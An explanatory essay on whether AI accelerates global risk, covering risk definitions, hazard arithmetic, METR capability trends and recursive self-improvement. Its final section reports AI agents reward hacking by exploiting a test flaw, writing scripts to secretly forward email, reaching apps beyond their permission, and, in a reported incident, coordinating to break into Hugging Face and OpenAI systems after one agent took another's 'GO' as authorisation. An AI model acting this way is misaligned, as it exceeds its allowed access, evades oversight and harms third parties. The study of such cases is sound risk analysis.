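# Artificial intelligence and accelerating global risk: unintended harm, misuse and the lag of governance

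## What does it mean to say that AI accelerates global risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science and technology of machines that process information in sophisticated ways, such as recognising images, translating, writing software and, increasingly, carrying out long tasks on their own. Many researchers, officials and developers believe that progress in AI raises the chance of a global disaster, and raises it faster as the systems improve. In short, they believe that AI accelerates global risk. Both "global risk" and "accelerates" have several meanings, so people who seem to disagree about the evidence are sometimes discussing different claims.

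### Catastrophic, existential and systemic risk

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does serious damage to human life or welfare across the world. There is no agreed threshold for how serious the damage must be. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, gives two examples in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a web page from its 2008 conference. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage does not count, but a pandemic that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion does, even if some region escapes. The institute deliberately left the range between them undecided. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold near the top of that range, at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

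Existential risk is narrower. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002, and Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applies it to anything that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. A pandemic that killed 10 million people would not qualify, because the world would recover. A global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify while killing far fewer. To explain why such outcomes carry special weight, Bostrom cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, contrary to what most people think, because killing everyone also prevents every later generation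 from existing. Someone can reject that ranking and still worry about global catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that the concept is partly a value judgement, since applying it requires deciding which futures count as ruined, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether more purely descriptive terms could replace it.

Systemic risk concerns how harm spreads. Helbing's *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013) contrasts independent failures with failures that cascade through a network, so that a small local fault can do disproportionate damage. One of its examples is a blackout that hits millions of people. The OECD's *Systemic Thinking for Policy Making* extends the idea to shocks that pass between economic, social and ecological systems, as in the financial crisis of 2007–08. A systemic failure can be a nuisance or a global catastrophe, so the term can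 overlap with the other two. The EU AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, instead reserve "systemic risk" for risks that are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale, whether or not one failure causes another.

### Where the argument came from

The worry is older than modern AI. In *Risk Society* (1986), the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that industrial societies had begun, through their own success, to produce dangers such as radiation and chemical pollution. He argued that these dangers crossed borders, and that insurance and other institutions built by earlier generations to manage risk could not handle them. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees warned that new technology, above all biotechnology, would let a few people do enormous harm by malice or by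 mistake. He gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the century.

By 2008, AI was counted among the global catastrophic risks, though as one of many. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) collected essays by 25 experts on dangers from nuclear war to general artificial intelligence. In the *Foreword*, Rees (2008) suggested that the twenty-first century may be a defining moment, even in a span of billions of years past and future.

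Bostrom argued that because humanity has survived asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, nature is unlikely to wipe it out in the next hundred. Humanity has no such track record with new technologies. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Sooner or later someone may draw a black one, a discovery that is easy to use, hugely destructive and impossible to defend against. The atomic bomb might have been such a ball if it did not need fissile material, which is rare and expensive to make. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century, and a one in ten chance from AI that does not share human aims. Ord based these figures on his own judgement rather than on the frequency of past events.

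### Accidents, misuse and structure

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI*, analysts mostly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse covered unethical uses of AI, most clearly malicious ones, such as faking a video to cause political disruption. Accidents covered systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and to one person, a criminal or a careless engineer, who could have prevented it by acting differently. In many situations, replacing that person would leave the risk about the same. They called this kind of risk structural.

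Their historical illustration is the railway network of 1914. Although the trains ran as designed, on one prominent but contested reading their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped to start and widen a war that many of them saw as defensive. An AI counterpart would be software that analyses sensor data well enough to locate an enemy's hidden missile submarines. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. A state that feared losing that ability might escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI.

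The categories overlap, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe show with Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018. The death can be classed under accident or structure, depending on how far back one traces the causes. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although early commentary had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also trying to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

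Negligence is also hard to classify as either accident or misuse. One commenter on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* reads it as saying that much, perhaps most, of the existential risk may come from negligent acts that nobody meant to end badly. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that the word "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" is the word that implies no one in particular is at fault. The term "unintended harm" avoids part of this disagreement because it covers any harm that neither the developer nor the user wanted, whether or not anyone was careless.

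A popular variant, from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), has four categories. It keeps malicious use, and its structural cause is the "AI race", the competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems. It splits the remaining risks into organisational risks and rogue AIs. Organisational risks are accidents like Chernobyl or Challenger, in which an organisation with a weak safety culture runs complex technology. Rogue AIs are systems that escape human control because of the aims they pursue. This split is useful because the remedies differ, and a better-run company may still not know how to give a system the right aims. No division is standard, though, and Chin lists more than a dozen and finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective".

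### Hazard and cumulative risk

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. (Chin follows safety engineers in using "hazard" to mean a potential source of harm, such as a dangerous AI model.) Cumulative risk is the chance that the catastrophe happens at any time within a given period. It equals one minus the product of the chances of getting through each year of that period without the catastrophe.

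If a hazard has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring each year, the chance of getting through 50 years without it is 0.999 to the 50th power, or 95.1 percent, which leaves a cumulative risk of about 5 percent. The yearly rate here is invented, but the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed the same rate for human extinction, which Bostrom converts into 9.5 percent a century.

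Now let the hazard start at 0.1 percent and double smoothly every ten years. By year 50 it stands at 3.2 percent a year. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives 0.1 percent × (10 / ln 2) × (2⁵ − 1), or about 0.447, and the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−0.447), about 36 percent. More than half of the accumulated hazard falls in the last decade. (If the hazard jumped only at the end of each decade, the answer would be 27 percent, so the shape of the curve matters as well as its doubling time.)

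The two cases differ little in their early years. Over the first decade, the cumulative risk is 1.0 percent under the constant hazard and 1.4 percent under the doubling hazard. An observer who saw ten years without a catastrophe would therefore learn almost nothing about which case applied. Such a record does not refute someone who fears a rising hazard, but it does not support them either, so they have to argue from what would cause the hazard to rise.

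Low risk estimates are also suspect because the analysis behind them may be wrong, a point Bostrom takes from work by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Suppose the estimated chance of a disaster is one in a million, but one in a thousand such analyses contains a mistake that invalidates its result. If the chance of disaster is one in a hundred when the analysis is wrong, the possibility of a mistake contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

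### Three claims in one word

"Accelerates" can mean that the hazard rate climbs over time, that catastrophe comes sooner than it would with slower AI or none, or that danger grows faster than protection. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours raises the third concern in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, warning that automated research might produce powerful new weapons before anyone can build robust protections against them. All three meanings differ from the acceleration of technology itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe that acceleration: hundreds of thousands of years passed before farming, thousands more before industry, and only centuries more before AI. This is a pattern in the speed of change, and concluding that danger is also growing requires a separate argument.

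A toy model helps distinguish the three claims. In this model, the hazard is the number of dangerous events in a year, such as attempted attacks or serious malfunctions, multiplied by the chance that any one of them gets past every safeguard. With one event a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of it getting through, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year.

The hazard can rise even if the other two claims are false. Suppose AI first halves the number of dangerous events, perhaps through better disease surveillance, and the number then gradually returns to one a year as more systems come into use. The hazard doubles from 0.05 to 0.1 percent but never exceeds its level without AI, so catastrophe comes no sooner. The safeguards still stop the same share of events.

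Catastrophe can also come sooner without the annual hazard rising over time. If reaching a mature and safe technology takes 50 dangerous steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the cumulative risk is about 5 percent. At one step a year, that risk is spread over 50 years. At five steps a year, it is concentrated in ten years, with a constant hazard of roughly 0.5 percent a year and none afterwards. Each step is as safe as before and the cumulative risk is the same, but any disaster would tend to come earlier. Whether real AI risk comes from steps like these (transition risk) or accumulates with time spent at a given level of technology (state risk) is a large, separate question.

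Danger can outgrow protection without raising the overall hazard. Suppose attackers' tools improve until two attempts in 1,000 succeed, while a spell of peace cuts the attempts to one every two years. The annual hazard stays at 0.1 percent, and the expected date of a catastrophe doesn't change. Protection would still have fallen behind, and few people would want to rely on the peace lasting.

Evidence for one claim does not transfer to the others. A trial showing that AI helps attackers more than defenders is evidence about protection, but it provides little evidence about the hazard unless we also know how many people will attempt attacks. Total risk likewise can't be determined from a forecast that very capable AI will arrive ten years early, because the forecast only concerns dates.

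### The case in six premises

The argument that AI accelerates global risk has no official version, but most versions rely on premises like the following. For each premise, one can say what would show it to be false.

1. AI capabilities grow fast. Several years in which new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) did no better than their predecessors on fresh, practical tasks would refute this. Stalled scores on an old test that models had already mastered would not.
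2. More capable systems do more unintended harm. Engineers have broken this pattern elsewhere: airliners became larger and faster while flying became safer. If the total harm from AI failures held steady or fell as capability and use rose, the premise would be false.
3. More capable systems increase misuse. A controlled trial could count against this, if people with an AI system did no better at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task than people with ordinary search tools. So could field evidence that defenders gain enough from the same systems to keep successful attacks from rising.
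4. Local harms can become global. The word "can" makes this the hardest premise to refute. It would take a demonstration that barriers such as manual fallbacks, or a variety of independent models, close off every plausible route. A run of serious failures that all stayed local would weaken the premise without finishing it.
5. Governance lags, a tendency that scholars of regulation call the pacing problem. The counterexample would be binding rules, with real enforcement, that regularly took effect before the capabilities they addressed reached the market.
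6. Competition prevents developers from slowing down voluntarily. Leading developers would have to hold back profitable systems for safety's sake, repeatedly and for long enough to lose ground, without rivals rushing into the gap. A short pause that cost nobody anything would be weak evidence.

Unintended harm and misuse are alternative routes to the same conclusion, so the argument needs only one of them. Someone who gives each of the six premises an 80 percent chance of being true and multiplies them as if they were independent gets 26 percent. Allowing for the alternative routes raises that to 39 percent. The premises are probably not independent, since very fast progress would itself make it harder for regulators to keep up, and links like this make it more likely that the premises are all true. These figures estimate the chance that the argument holds, which differs from the chance of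 a catastrophe.

A false premise would not show that AI is safe, either. 80,000 Hours makes its case in five claims, starting with AI replacing human labour and rapidly transforming society. It adds that people can reject these claims and still have reason to worry, because AI could be used to design new biological weapons even if humans still did most jobs.

If the six premises hold, they give good reason to expect the hazard to rise, and some reason to expect danger to grow faster than protection. They do not establish that catastrophe comes sooner than it would have if AI had developed more slowly, because none of them compares fast development with slow development.

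## How fast is AI improving, and is it speeding up its own development?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon, which is now among the best-known evidence for the first premise, that AI capabilities grow fast. Most other AI tests produce a percentage score, which stops rising once a model has nearly full marks and gives little idea of what the model could do at work.

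### Measuring AI by the length of a task

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can mark. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, though for some tasks METR has to rely on an expert's guess. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

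METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and that agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. An agent with that horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed had little background knowledge of the work, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could do.

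| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. This changed the results, including GPT-5's, which had been 2 hours 17 minutes on the older set. In March, METR lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent after correcting a statistical mistake.

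### Three doubling times

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January update gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. *When AI builds itself*, published in June by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts it at roughly four months. These figures differ partly because they cover different periods and the trend steepened partway through. Forecasts depend heavily on which figure is used. Starting from 16 hours, a year of growth leads to a horizon of about 52 hours with a doubling time of seven months, 128 hours with four months, and 275 hours with 89 days.

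The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, attributes it to reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding successful attempts. Spending on this method could grow very quickly while it was a small part of the computing budget, but it can't grow faster than the whole budget for long. The post therefore predicts a return to a slower trend in 2026 or 2027.

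METR's existing tasks could not settle the question because the best models already succeeded at nearly all of them. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The suite has few very long tasks, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the times humans would need for many of those were guessed, not measured. When a model succeeds at almost every task, the data barely constrain the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings.

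In November METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are still rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a more mixed account from MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

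The horizon is also hard to interpret because equal multiples of human time need not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming equal steps. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the horizon's rapid growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025. It can't explain the growth from one hour to five during 2025, which took about nine months, a doubling every 3.7 months.

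### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, depends less on any one set of tasks because it combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. It gives more credit for success on the harder ones. Epoch estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, tracks its own version and gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

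According to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, every five points gained on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five. At that ratio, a gain of 14 points a year would mean the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year would mean every 3.7 months. The two measures agree fairly well on a doubling time of about four months, but they are not independent, because the conversion was fitted to METR's data and both rely heavily on tasks with clear answers.

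Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. Steady growth of 14 points a year is a straight line on the index but exponential growth in hours, and neither scale is the true one. A claim that progress has sped up is more convincing when the slope changes on a fixed scale, but even then nobody knows whether a point gained near the top is worth the same as one gained lower down.

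### How AI could speed up AI research

When researchers find a better way to train models, the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model. That model then helps with the research by writing code, running experiments and perhaps suggesting ideas, so the next improvement arrives sooner and produces a still better assistant. People call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about how strong it has to be to count. In an informal note from METR (2026), two researchers list commentators who apply the term to any feedback at all and others who reserve it for fully autonomous development. A company can therefore announce that recursive self-improvement has begun while a critic denies it, even when they agree on the facts.

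The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not. They start from a standard economic model of innovation. Let A be the level of software, meaning how efficiently an AI company turns computing power into capability, and let L be the amount of research labour. New improvements arrive at the rate

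dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here λ is the return to research labour, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Now suppose that AI does the research, and that the supply of research labour rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives a growth rate of

(dA/dt) / A = A^(λ−β), up to a constant.

Each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if β is larger. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

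Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

| β − λ | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 6th doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 6 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| +0.2 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 24 months | 20.2 years |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so fast that even infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 years in total. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely good by the end of that period. No real process does this, so λ and β must change at some point, and the rapid growth would be temporary. Even so, ten doublings would improve software about a thousandfold, and most of the practical consequences would arrive well before the date when the formula reaches infinity.

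The last row is less dramatic but easy to underrate. Suppose that λ is 0.8 and β is 1. With a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, and ten doublings would take more than a thousand years. With AI supplying the labour, they take 20. So AI can speed up research enormously while progress still slows down over time. (Real companies have kept growth going by hiring more people and buying more computers, which this simple version leaves out.)

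### Which case are we in?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the intelligence of self-improving systems probably won't keep accelerating long enough for them to far surpass people. One reason he gives is that good ideas become harder to find, citing evidence that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that research speeds up only as much as its slowest essential step, that improvement faces physical limits, and that large increases in computing power have tended to produce modest gains in performance.

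Part of the reply is that the model already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas, as β, and showing that β is positive doesn't show that it exceeds λ. AI companies might also be able to add researchers by copying AI systems, whereas the chip industry had to hire people. Cunningham and colleagues agree with Thorstad about the history. In traditional industries, and on the estimates they review for software, progress does not sustain its own acceleration without additional feedback. But they doubt that the history settles the question, because AI's contribution to its own research is an additional feedback of this kind.

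The objection that some steps in research could stay slow is harder to answer. AI companies use much of their computing power for experiments, so a thousand AI assistants would be of limited use if they had to share the same chips. Data could also run short, or people might remain better at choosing which ideas to pursue. Any of these limits would lower λ as AI automated the easy parts of research.

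Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive, doubling productivity at least every five points. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since companies began using coding agents has been about 9 percent per point, which doubles productivity about every eight points. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so it may not stay below the threshold next year. In their note, two of the researchers call this calibration very loose.

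### The evidence from inside the companies

Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to company figures reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines of code without regard to quality. More code also does not necessarily mean better models.

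More direct evidence came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) relays a tentative estimate of about 80 percent for AI's share in October 2026.

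Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes through the reasoning in steps:

1. Capability comes from training compute as well as from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, the methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
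2. Better methods come from experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments does not speed up, the boost to labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still. This brings the estimate to about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff report being around 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, which is close to Cotra's figure. However, these self-reports are weak support for that figure because they came from informal polls. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people are poor at answering such questions accurately.

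The twofold figure is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. That drop fits Naam's suggestion that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. But Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, so anyone who watches only public releases could miss it.

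Outsiders can't resolve this because they can't see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR reported no sign of major bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, which would be the best available answer to Thorstad if others could check it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

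Anthropic has been more cautious than Cotra. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when overall progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its August risk report, the company found no sustained acceleration of that size, and in the filing for its autumn share sale it said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company has already crossed it.

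Even a confirmed doubling would not settle whether λ − β is positive or negative. It would show that research sped up, but that could happen once and then fade. In self-sustaining acceleration, the pace would keep rising with no extra growth in staff or computers, and about a year of data from one company is too little to tell whether this is happening. If the staff's self-reports were accurate, they would be weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, since the reported productivity gain doubled within a few months. But Anthropic's index may have risen by more than five points in that time, in which case even an accurately reported gain would fall short of the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

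### Real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents succeed at the tasks the company's researchers actually give them, which are messier than benchmark tasks. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models.

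Naam uses this data to argue that the well-known charts greatly overstate the length of real tasks that AI agents can complete. At an 80 percent success rate, he estimates this length at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from the benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some gap was predictable because an expert who knows the project works much faster than the contractors METR timed, but Naam notes that previous estimates of this effect were no more than about tenfold. He also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete at the same success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

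The gap in level is convincing. The claim about slow growth is weaker, because an 80 percent standard is very sensitive to failures that have little to do with task length. If one in five assignments were impossible or too ambiguous to complete, even a perfect agent could score no higher than 80 percent, however short the tasks. Naam adjusts for this, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain. The same company's data show faster growth at lower success rates. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is in line with the slower METR trend, though researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

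In a harder test, METR examined whether agents can find improvements that skilled people have missed. It gave six models the code from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimates that each further one percent took a person about 16 hours. The Decoder reports that the agents, with up to $10,000 each to spend, made only small gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples within its reach. A large early harvest is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on a tree that people have already stripped. By the same reasoning, small gains on a heavily optimized problem are a poor guide to how agents would do in research areas where nobody has looked very hard.

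### Why a faster trend is not yet a measure of danger

This evidence supports the premise that capabilities are growing fast and makes it likely that AI is contributing to the speed, but it does not show how dangerous the systems are. In the toy model of hazard, the yearly risk is the number of dangerous events multiplied by the chance that one gets past every safeguard. The time horizon measures neither. A longer horizon could raise both, or it could help defenders find faults sooner. Tests of how well AI can attack computer networks are a better guide to that particular threat.

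In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. But METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Speed still matters because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to design and test. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every seven months, it will be 3.3 times as long when the safeguard is ready as when the work began. If it doubles every four months, it will be eight times as long.

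## How do AI systems cause harm that nobody intended?

The second premise of the argument is that more capable systems do more unintended harm. The harm may come from a model that has learned to pursue the wrong goal, from people who give a model too much access or test it carelessly, or from many systems acting together when no single one would have done much damage. All of these causes were present in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

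### Models that pursue the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning rewards a model according to a score that stands in for what the developer wants, and the model can raise that score in ways the developer did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from about ten years earlier, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

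That shortcut was easy to spot and hurt nobody. A more capable model can find shortcuts that its developers don't know exist. OpenAI describes an agent whose task was to recreate a piece of software. The agent used an unknown flaw in the testing system to reach the original, copied it and earned a high reward. In its written reasoning it asked whether this was allowed, then carried on. Complex cheating of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face incident, and the rewards reinforced it. The most direct reason to expect unintended harm to grow with capability is that a better problem-solver can exploit more of the gaps in the same scoring rule.

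Even if the score is flawless, a model can learn behaviour that works in training but goes wrong elsewhere. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still handled the game's obstacles well, but it had learned to reach the end rather than get the coin. The training score could not have shown this because both aims had led to the same actions during training.

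Real cases are harder to diagnose. OpenAI trains some of its agents to work in teams, and it believes this training led agents without team tools to look for ways to contact one another. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports another case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. After its context was reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from a safety measure, namely training models to resist prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads).

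### Access, interaction and organisation

An agent can only do damage through the tools and accounts it can reach, so security engineers try to give every program the least access its task requires. This is hard with a general-purpose assistant, which has no fixed task and becomes more useful as its access grows. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, relaying Reuters, describes a Meta employee whose Muse assistant reminded them to answer a private message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The employee could not recall giving it access to other apps. Meta called such cases isolated. The article also cites NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, which found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to reach apps on staff accounts. They got no data, but one owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own.

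Testing AI agents one at a time can miss risks that arise when they interact, since one agent's output can become another's instruction. During the Hugging Face incident, an agent paused because it recognised that the code it was about to run there was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead, although no person had authorised it.

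Organisations also cause harm through simpler failures, such as connecting a test to the real internet by mistake, leaving a monitor switched off, or not passing a warning to someone who could act on it. Even a careful company can fail in these ways. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the lapses described in Anthropic's August report include a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

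### The Hugging Face incident

The incident began with ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so it ran this one with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Many of the tasks may have no solution. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness.

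OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Most of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents shared an internal service for installing software, and on 8 July one agent with an impossible task used it to post a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

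The agents divided up the work. Some looked for security flaws and others for passwords, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments. One group complained on the board that another kept blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The break-in began the next day and involved about 700 agents. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. More than 90 percent of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined quickly, though some may have contributed only briefly. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

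Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. By then, agents had turned back to OpenAI's networks and gained administrator access to a research cluster. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

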